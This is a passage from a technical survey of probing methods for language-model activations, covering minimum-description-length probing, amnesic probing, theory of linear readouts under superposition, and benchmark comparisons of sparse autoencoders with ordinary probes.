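Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did propose a measure of ease. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

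L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels to send, and she sends the first 100 uncompressed, which takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 gives each remaining label a probability of 0.9, each takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237 bits. If the labels are harder to learn and the probe gives each a probability of only 0.6, each takes 0.74 bits, and the total is about 763. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 examples, but the code lengths would still differ.

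A second version of the code sends the probe's weights as well:

L = KL(β‖α) − average of Σ log₂ p(label | activation)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, and therefore how long a description of the probe must be. The average is over weights drawn from β. The two versions gave similar results.

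Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embeddings, before any context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, from the block-by-block version:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
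| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags required a much longer code. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy on this layer gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while ranking them by code length never did.

However, the two methods disagree about the contextual layers. Selectivity is higher on layer 2, while the real tags have a shorter code on layer 1. These results are compatible because selectivity goes up when words are harder to recognise, and code length depends on how quickly a probe can learn the tags. Which layer represents parts of speech best therefore depends on which measure is meant.

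### Removing what the probe found

None of these measures shows whether the network uses the information. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing and cites evidence on both sides. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the activations. But Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, by Voita and Titov's measure, the more a model's predictions agreed with it. Ease of extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a property.

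A more direct test is to delete the information and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. For a probe with weights w, they replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

This removes the part of h that lies along w, so the probe's score is the same for every input. Another probe may still detect the property along a different direction, so they train a new one, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the edited activations to the rest of BERT and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

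Any edit might damage the model, so researchers who delete the directions that encode a property also delete an equal number of random directions for comparison. They then give the model the correct labels for the property and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the drop in accuracy.

With the edit at BERT's last layer and the word visible in the input, BERT's normal accuracy was 94%. The table gives the results for four of the six properties, in per cent:

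| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start of a phrase 26 points better than guessing, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot. In a related run with the target word hidden, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is very few for a correlation.

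BERT does not seem to ignore phrase boundaries entirely. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removal at some middle layers also had an effect. The table shows only that the last step of the network doesn't need the boundaries when the word is already visible.

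The hidden-word experiments also make layer-by-layer accuracy curves harder to interpret. Probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing that information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probe accuracy may therefore peak well after the network starts to depend on the information.

The removal method was too crude for some properties. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from activations with 768 entries. Accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell to 12% when they deleted 738 random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion on two of the three, so the method failed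 the control for those two.

They then tried two gentler methods. For each category, mean projection removes one direction, the category's average activation minus the average of all the others. LEACE, a related method, provably removes everything a linear classifier could use. For grammatical relations, mean projection removed 41 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE lowered it to 86.8%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but most of the original 87-point drop came from damage to other information. The remaining effect differs by a factor of two between the methods, so I wouldn't rely on its exact size.

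Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries. The original phrase-boundary result is less exposed to the problem, because the method removed only 36 directions for phrase starts and 22 for phrase ends, and random deletions of that size did almost no harm. All three methods are also limited to removing what a linear classifier can read. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that probes on later layers could read a property again after they had removed it from an earlier one. If removal at a middle layer has no effect, the network may have rebuilt the information from what was left.

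### Controls in current work

Recent studies design their controls to test for the shortcut most likely in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, and saved the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then asked the same question again, told the model to answer directly, and pasted in one saved activation just before the answer. If the model answered correctly, they labelled that activation "recovering"; if not, they labelled it "failed".

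Linear probes separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen on held-out questions. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a token's position in the reasoning.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this. One gives every activation at a given position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did for words. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labelled as successes. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUROC of only 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen. The mean within-position selectivity, which is the difference in AUROC between the real probes and these controls, was 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so most of the signal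 above chance is not about position. These differences can't be compared with the 26 points for ELMo, which measure accuracy. Qwen's probe clearly failed on questions about causal judgement, with an AUROC of 0.52 and a selectivity of 0.04.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets three conditions for using the word "encode". A linear readout must recover the answer that the evidence supports. It must also give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the text reverses the causal direction, which guards against a readout that only tracks the wording. Finally, sham and random-direction controls must stay at chance.

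Even a readout that passes such tests can disagree with what the model outputs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final layer using only trials where the model had picked the wrong answer. In one setting the probe found the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The model's own output is a linear readout of that same layer, so the correct answer was linearly readable there even though the output weights favoured a wrong one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared decoding with intervention in four models. In Qwen3 14B, the relation between a concept and its parent category was often reasonably easy to decode, but intervening on the directions involved only weakly affected which word the model predicted.

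One reason for such gaps is that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the concept. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers the concept exactly. It gives the second entry as much weight as the first, although the second entry alone contains no information about the concept. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from average activations instead of probe weights.

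Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to look for this kind of mismatch inside a truth probe. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Because an SAE rebuilds h as a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ)

They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by the size of w·dᵢ, and ranked them again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 in each ranking had 12 latents in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

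The researchers then deleted groups of latents from the residual stream. Removing 16 latents that were high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing a matched set that was high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. The comparison favored the shared latents because the researchers had chosen them partly for their influence on the output. When they picked the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the shared and probe-only latents narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

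Ranking latents by w·dᵢ ignores zᵢ, the latent's activity, and a rarely active latent contributes little to the probe's score however well its direction matches. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 latents by their contribution, using both direction and activity, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers. Deleting the 16 latents that best matched the probe's direction changed 6.1%.

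## Theory: what a linear readout can and cannot recover

A researcher who has labels for a concept has two theoretical reasons to expect an ordinary probe to beat one trained on SAE latents. First, an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about the concept than the activation does, and they usually contain less because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Second, training fits the ordinary probe's weights to the label, while the SAE learns its latents without using the label.

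Neither reason is decisive. A layer can lose information and still make a label easier for a linear classifier to read, as in the two-pixel network. The case for SAEs is that their codes might do this for many concepts at once.

### Why sparsity should help

Suppose one SAE latent responds only to French text, and a researcher has 100 labelled texts to train a classifier for French. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, so an ordinary probe could almost certainly separate 100 texts even if their labels were random. A perfect score on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned to detect French.

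Now suppose the classifier may use only one of 16,384 latents and a cut-off. With 100 texts, there are at most 101 places to put the cut-off and two choices for which side means "yes", which gives at most about 3.3 million classifiers. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 texts, so a classifier that fits all 100 labels is extremely unlikely to have done so by luck.

Sparsity could also protect against accidental patterns in the training data. If most of the French training texts are recipes, an ordinary probe may put some weight on directions for cooking, and English recipes will then get higher scores than they should. A classifier limited to one latent can use either the French latent or the cooking latent, but not both, and the French latent fits the labels better. This protection disappears if every French training text is a recipe and no other text is, because both latents then fit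 equally well.

All of this assumes the concept is a simple function of a few latents. If an SAE has no latent for French and spreads the signal over hundreds of others, a classifier limited to 16 of them will miss much of it. The count above also exaggerates the advantage, since the usual penalty on large weights makes it harder for an ordinary probe to fit random labels. Kantamneni and colleagues used their 113 datasets to test whether the advantage holds in practice.

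### A label that no straight boundary separates

Another argument for sparse codes is that linear probes cannot recover some labels. Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers often confuse the linear representation hypothesis with the claim that a linear probe can recover each concept from the activation. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the hypothesis can be true even though a linear probe cannot recover every concept.

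The three directions from the earlier worked example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, are enough to show this. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, at most two concepts are present at once, and the label is "yes" when the strength of the first concept, z₁, is above 0.5. Here are three possible inputs:

| Strengths (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | yes | (0.45, 0.78) |
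| (0.9, 0, 0.9) | yes | (0.45, −0.78) |
| (0.45, 0, 0) | no | (0.45, 0) |

The "no" activation is exactly halfway between the two "yes" activations. A linear probe's score at the midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends, so if both "yes" cases score above the cut-off, the "no" case must too. No linear probe can therefore classify all three correctly, even though the rule z₁ > 0.5 is a linear boundary in the space of strengths.

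This happens because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. For example, (0.9, 0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 0, 0) produce the same activation, and only the rule that at most two concepts are present excludes the first. With that rule, each activation has exactly one possible set of strengths. A decoder has to use the rule to recover them, so a linear probe, which can't use it, fails.

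An SAE probe can do better here. The SAE from the worked example gives the three inputs the latents (0.45, 0.45, 0), (0.45, 0, 0.45) and (0.45, 0, 0). The latents add up to 0.9 in both "yes" cases and 0.45 in the "no" case, so a classifier that adds them and uses a cut-off of 0.7 gets all three right. The encoder's weighted sums are linear in the activation, but the ReLU makes the latents non-linear, so SAE probes are not a restricted kind of linear probe.

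This SAE doesn't fully solve the problem, though. The strengths (0.52, 0.2, 0) give the latents (0.42, 0, 0), and the label is "yes". The "no" case has a first latent of 0.45. An input with only the first concept, at strength 0.9, has a first latent of 0.9 and the label "yes". The other latents are zero in all three cases, so no linear classifier on the latents can label all three correctly.

### A perfect probe that fails on a new combination

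The same geometry explains how a probe can do perfectly in training and then fail. Suppose the training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe with the weights w = (1, 0.58) has dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with the three directions, so its score is

w·h = z₁ − z₃

In the training data, this score equals z₁ whenever concept 1 is present and is never positive otherwise. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore classifies every training example correctly. But when concepts 1 and 3 appear together, the score is too low by z₃, so it is zero for the input (0.9, 0, 0.9). For this new combination, if both strengths are uniformly random, the probe detects only a quarter of the "yes" cases and its accuracy is 62.5%.

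Barin Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy for other angles when the first direction is twice as long as the others. For angles of 120 degrees, their formula gives 75%. All the errors in their setting are missed positives, which would be more worrying than false positives if the label marked a dangerous level of something.

The example depends on a label about strength. If every concept present has a strength of 0.9, and the label is only whether the first one is present, then a vertical boundary at 0.2 classifies every allowed combination correctly. Many labels that researchers probe for, such as whether a text is in French, are closer to labels about presence.

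### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how the problem scales. If a probe with weights bᵢ reads concept i from an activation, its score is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·dᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·dⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other concepts present and is the interference. Suppose k concepts can be present at once and the error has to stay below ε for every possible combination. In the worst case all the interference pushes the same way, so each overlap bᵢ·dⱼ can be only about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k².

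Carefully chosen directions don't help much. Garg and colleagues prove that if d is too small, some concept's probe must overlap with at least 2k other concepts by more than ε/k in magnitude. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input containing exactly k of the corresponding concepts shifts the probe's score by more than ε from its correct value.

A non-linear decoder needs far fewer dimensions. This follows from compressed sensing, a theory from the mid-2000s about recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. The decoder searches for the code with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activation. The table compares the bounds for m concepts, with all unknown constants set to one:

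| Readout | Dimensions | With m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoding, enough | k·ln(m/k) | about 920 |
| Linear, minimum needed | (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k) | about 20,000 |
| Linear, enough | k²·ln m | about 138,000 |

Barin Pacela and colleagues compare the first two figures with the 4,096 entries in a typical transformer's residual stream, which would be plenty for sparse decoding but far too few for linear probes. The exact figures mean little, because the real constants are not one and the linear bounds also depend on ε. It is more reliable to compare how the bounds grow. All three grow only logarithmically with m, so a layer can store far more concepts than it has dimensions with either kind of readout, but the two differ in how many concepts can be present at once.

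Garg and colleagues also prove that adding an offset and a ReLU to a probe, which gives it the same form as a single SAE latent, doesn't lower the minimum. The ReLU never reverses the order of two scores, so if a cut-off on the latent separates the two classes, a cut-off on the weighted sum inside it does too. However, a ReLU can improve an estimate of a concept's strength. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two concepts stored in one dimension. As the concepts become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both strengths almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained. If the activation is h = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the concepts' strengths, ReLU(h) equals z₁ unless both concepts are present. An SAE probe that combines many latents is a small two-layer network, a kind of decoder that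 Garg and colleagues leave for future work.

Their analysis also helps explain why the encoder and decoder weights of an SAE latent often point in different directions. The direction that reads a concept only has to be nearly perpendicular to what the other concepts add, as the weights (1, 0.58) were for concept 2. Garg and colleagues construct a case where linear probes work even though the direction that reads each concept is almost perpendicular to the one the concept adds. But if all the vectors involved have a length close to 1, the two directions must nearly coincide.

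### One concept in ordinary text

These bounds apply to reading every one of a million concepts from every possible combination of 100. A probe for one concept needs much less, because the concept might share its dimension with almost no other concepts, and the probe only has to work on the texts it is used on.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 other concepts are present at full strength and all interfere in the same direction, they shift a probe's score by about 100/64, or 1.6, which is more than the shift of 1 from a concept at full strength. But if the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √100/64, or 0.16. A cut-off at 0.5 is then about three standard deviations from the average score of either class, and the probe gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs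 wrong. Even then, if the concept were present in only 1 in 10,000 tokens, most of the probe's positive results would be false.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this reasoning into a theorem. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, then for any one combination of k concepts, all m readouts are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

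d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

The required number of dimensions now grows with k rather than k². For a million concepts, 100 of them present, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,000 dimensions. The same argument for a single concept replaces m with 1 and gives about 4,200, close to the width of a real model. Garg and colleagues' construction for all combinations would need about 2.6 million dimensions with its constants included.

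Older work on classifying compressed data also gives reason for optimism about individual probes. *Finding needles in compressed haystacks* (Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2012) showed that a linear classifier trained on compressed data is, with high probability, almost as accurate as the best one on the original data. *On Linear Separability under Linear Compression* (McVay, Liu and Narayanan, 2022) shows that two classes separated by a flat boundary remain separable if compression changes the dot product of any two inputs by less than the squared margin, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The 120-degree example badly violates this condition, because the squared margin of its three points is at most 0.15 and compression changes the dot product of the two "yes" cases from 0.81 to −0.41. The 2022 paper's bound on the number of dimensions also grows with the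 length of the inputs, which increases as more concepts are present, so it doesn't guarantee that a number of dimensions proportional to k is enough.

Real concepts don't have random directions either. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and can have similar directions. This overlap helps a probe on most texts, because each concept is evidence for the other, but the overlap can mislead the probe on a text about Christmas in July. A probe is therefore most likely to fail on unusual combinations, even if it does very well on ordinary held-out data.

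### The amortisation gap

Given a dictionary, classical sparse coding searches separately for each activation's code, minimising the same kind of loss as an SAE with an L1 penalty. The usual algorithms, such as FISTA, start with a code of zeros. Each step compares the reconstruction with h, adjusts all the strengths to reduce the error, and shrinks small values to zero. Take the activation (0.45, 0.78) in the 120-degree example, and suppose the strengths can't be negative and the penalty is negligible. A basic version of this algorithm gives each of the first two concepts a strength of 0.3, 0.5, 0.63 and 0.72 in its first four steps, then approaches the correct answer of 0.9. An SAE encoder, by contrast, takes only one step and returns 0.45 for each.

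Researchers call the SAE's approach amortised because the encoder learns to infer codes once, during training, and then needs little computation to encode each new activation. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best code for the same activation. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code every time.

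A standard SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear layer must have an amortisation gap when at least two concepts are present and there are more concepts than dimensions, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. The encoder may produce thousands of weighted sums, but they contain only as many independent numbers as h does, and applying the same simple function to each sum separately isn't enough to recover every code.

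They also measured the gap on simulated activations with 16 concepts, 3 present at a time, in 8 dimensions. When the encoders were trained on the true codes, the strengths inferred by one with a wide hidden layer had a correlation with the true strengths about 0.1 higher than those inferred by the SAE encoder. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding inferred the strengths more than 10% better than the SAE.

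It isn't clear that better codes are easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 activations and used automated interpretation to score 500 latents from each. They used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The median was about 0.6 for the SAE and for a form of sparse coding, and 0.83 for an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder. They had not optimised sparse coding for a dictionary of that size, so its result may be too low.

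### Wrong directions matter more than the encoder

Vompa suggests that one-step encoders could explain why SAEs fail on new combinations of concepts. Barin Pacela and colleagues tested the encoder and the dictionary separately and found that the dictionary was the bigger problem.

The experiment simulated activations with between 50 and 10,000 concepts, 10 of them present at a time, and again used the label z₁ > 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only alongside concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only alongside concepts from the second half in the test data. The same kind of classifier was trained on the codes from each method, and the results were compared with those of a linear probe.

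Sparse coding with the true dictionary had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size, so the task is solvable. In practice the true dictionary is unknown, and classical dictionary learning estimates it by alternating between finding codes for the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to fit them. With up to 500 concepts, this method had an accuracy of 0.92, against 0.83 for the linear probe. With more concepts, the learned dictionary got worse and the method became less accurate than the probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

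The decline with size may be partly due to a shortage of data. These runs used 5,000 training examples, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. With 10,000 concepts and 10 present in each example, each concept appeared only about five times. Barin Pacela and colleagues tried up to 100,000 examples, but only with 100 concepts. The correlation between the recovered and true strengths rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 for classical dictionary learning once it had 1,000 examples. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data. A shortage of data therefore doesn't explain the SAEs' failure with 100 concepts, but it could explain some of the decline with 10,000.

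To test whether the encoder was at fault, the researchers kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. The correlation with the true strengths hardly improved, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most SAEs, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. With 5,000 concepts, choosing a better penalty λ raised the correlation for some SAEs from 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the 0.95 for the true dictionary.

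The SAEs mostly learned the wrong directions. With 100 concepts, the directions from classical dictionary learning had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, where 1 means identical, and most SAEs scored well below that. TopK was an exception at 0.93, and its codes also did much better in this experiment than in the one on training data. With 5,000 concepts, neither SAEs nor classical dictionary learning exceeded about 0.35.

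The encoders also activated mostly the wrong latents. With 5,000 concepts, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per input, and only about 1 in 100 of them matched a concept that was present. TopK SAEs activated the right number of latents, but about 97% were wrong. A more powerful encoder didn't fix the problem with new combinations either. In the three-concept example, adding a hidden layer made recovery almost perfect on the combinations in the training data, but the SAE encoded the new combination as one of the old ones.

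The simulations also support the distinction between reading one concept and reading all of them. With 10,000 concepts, linear readouts trained to recover every concept's strength had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true values, and most concepts could not be read linearly. The best single readout still predicted the label on new combinations with an AUROC of about 0.93.

### The same methods on a language model

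Barin Pacela and colleagues then compared the three methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using eight text-classification datasets and dictionaries with 16,384 directions. Classical dictionary learning averaged 95.79% accuracy, a probe on the raw activations averaged 95.62%, and a TopK SAE averaged 94.63%. Dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, dictionary learning scored 92.38%, and the SAE and the probe both scored 92.21%.

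The result shows that sparse coding is practical at this scale and that a better dictionary can remove the SAE's disadvantage. But sparse coding beats the probe by less than 0.2 points on both models, which would rarely justify the extra computation. The datasets also don't deliberately include new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. Barin Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody has yet measured how often real probes fail in the way the 120-degree example predicts.

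## Tests of sparse autoencoders against known features and random baselines

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. They instead test SAEs in two ways. Some build artificial activations from directions they chose, then check whether an SAE finds those directions. Others compare a trained SAE with one that could learn little, either because parts of it are random or because its activations come from an untrained network.

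### Activations built from known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use 16,384 artificial concepts, which they call features, in activations with 768 entries. Each feature gets a random direction of length 1, and a short optimisation reduces the overlaps between directions. Generating an activation then takes three steps:

1. Choose which features are present. Their frequencies are very uneven, and some features tend to occur together. About two-thirds belong to family trees, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together.
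2. Give each of these features a strength, typically 4 or 5. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
3. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results and add a fixed offset.

On average, 34 features are present at a time. The linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in this data, so if an SAE fails here, the failure must have another cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million activations each. They used only 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more concepts than any SAE has latents.

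To score an SAE, they match each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and count any value above zero as a prediction that the feature is present. Precision is the share of these predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent that fires only when the feature is present but misses half of its occurrences has an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is a poor measure here because, for a feature present in 1% of activations, a classifier that always answers "absent" is 99% accurate but has an F1 of 0.

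The best SAEs reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968.

Some gap is expected, because the probes were trained on 2 million activations labelled with the right answers, while the SAEs were trained on a hundred times as many activations without labels. Each probe's cut-off was also chosen to maximise F1 on validation data, whereas the cut-off for every latent was zero. The two averages cover different sets of features, since each latent counts towards whichever feature it matched. The difference of 0.09 is therefore only a rough measure of what the SAEs lose compared with the probes. The test data also had the same mix of combinations as the probes' training data, so the results don't show how well the probes work on unseen combinations.

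Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, and no L0 between 15 and 45 gave a near-perfect F1.

A more elaborate encoder didn't help either. A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. These SAEs had the best reconstructions of the five types but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstructions improved while the F1 scores and the match with the true directions got worse. They conclude that the SAEs used the extra flexibility to fit the interference between features.

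### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues set a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at a time. With random directions, the typical interference from the other 19 is about 0.44 times the strength of a single feature, compared with about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. In other respects the test was easy, because the features were independent and the SAEs had exactly the right width and L0.

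The researchers measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. They also compared each true direction with the closest one in the dictionary.

When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more latents than others. At a cosine similarity above 0.8, it found only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

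When the features occurred with more realistic, uneven frequencies, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The test with uneven feature frequencies is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. The frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000, so the most common 9% of features account for roughly 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance by correctly learning only the common features. This can't account for the results when all features were equally common, where three types of SAE produced decent reconstructions from almost entirely wrong directions.

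It isn't clear that TopK solves the problem. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK was also the exception in one of Barin Pacela and colleagues' simulations. But on real activations it had no comparable advantage over SAEs with random parts.

The ranking of the other types also differs between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs the best of five types, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of similarity, and either could explain the disagreement.

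### How SAEBench tests real SAEs

The standard tests for SAEs trained on real models come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which collected eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs.

The probing test trains an SAE probe to detect a labelled concept, such as a profession, a language or a news topic. The probe uses the top k latents, chosen as in Kantamneni and colleagues' probes, but k is only 1, 2 or 5. High accuracy means that a few latents are enough to identify the concept. It does not show whether the SAE would beat an ordinary probe, which can use the whole activation.

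For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on k entries of the residual stream. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.65, and every SAE did clearly better. Some of the SAEs' advantage could come from having more candidates to choose from, since an SAE may have 65,000 latents while the residual stream has only 2,304 entries.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues checked this with three baselines, each of which trains like a normal SAE except for one part:

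- **Frozen decoder.** Every latent's direction is random and stays fixed. The encoder learns when to use it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide which inputs activate a latent are random and stay fixed. Only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

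The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. The causal editing test changes latents so that, for example, the model gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the city's language.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
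| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretation, measured as the share of passages classified correctly. The baselines reached 0.87, and guessing would give 0.5.

None of the three baselines comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on one-latent probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder is close on editing but far behind on probing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They explained more variance in all 30 comparisons.

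The decoder baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Probing uses only the latents' values, which the encoder computes, and the encoder trains freely in both baselines. The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also move away from their random starting points. The cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept and turns straight towards it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with that concept, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

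Korznikov and colleagues correctly stress that such a decoder has practically no chance of matching a given concept's direction exactly, but it can still align strongly with it. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31 to the concept's direction. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while the one-latent probing score barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.64.

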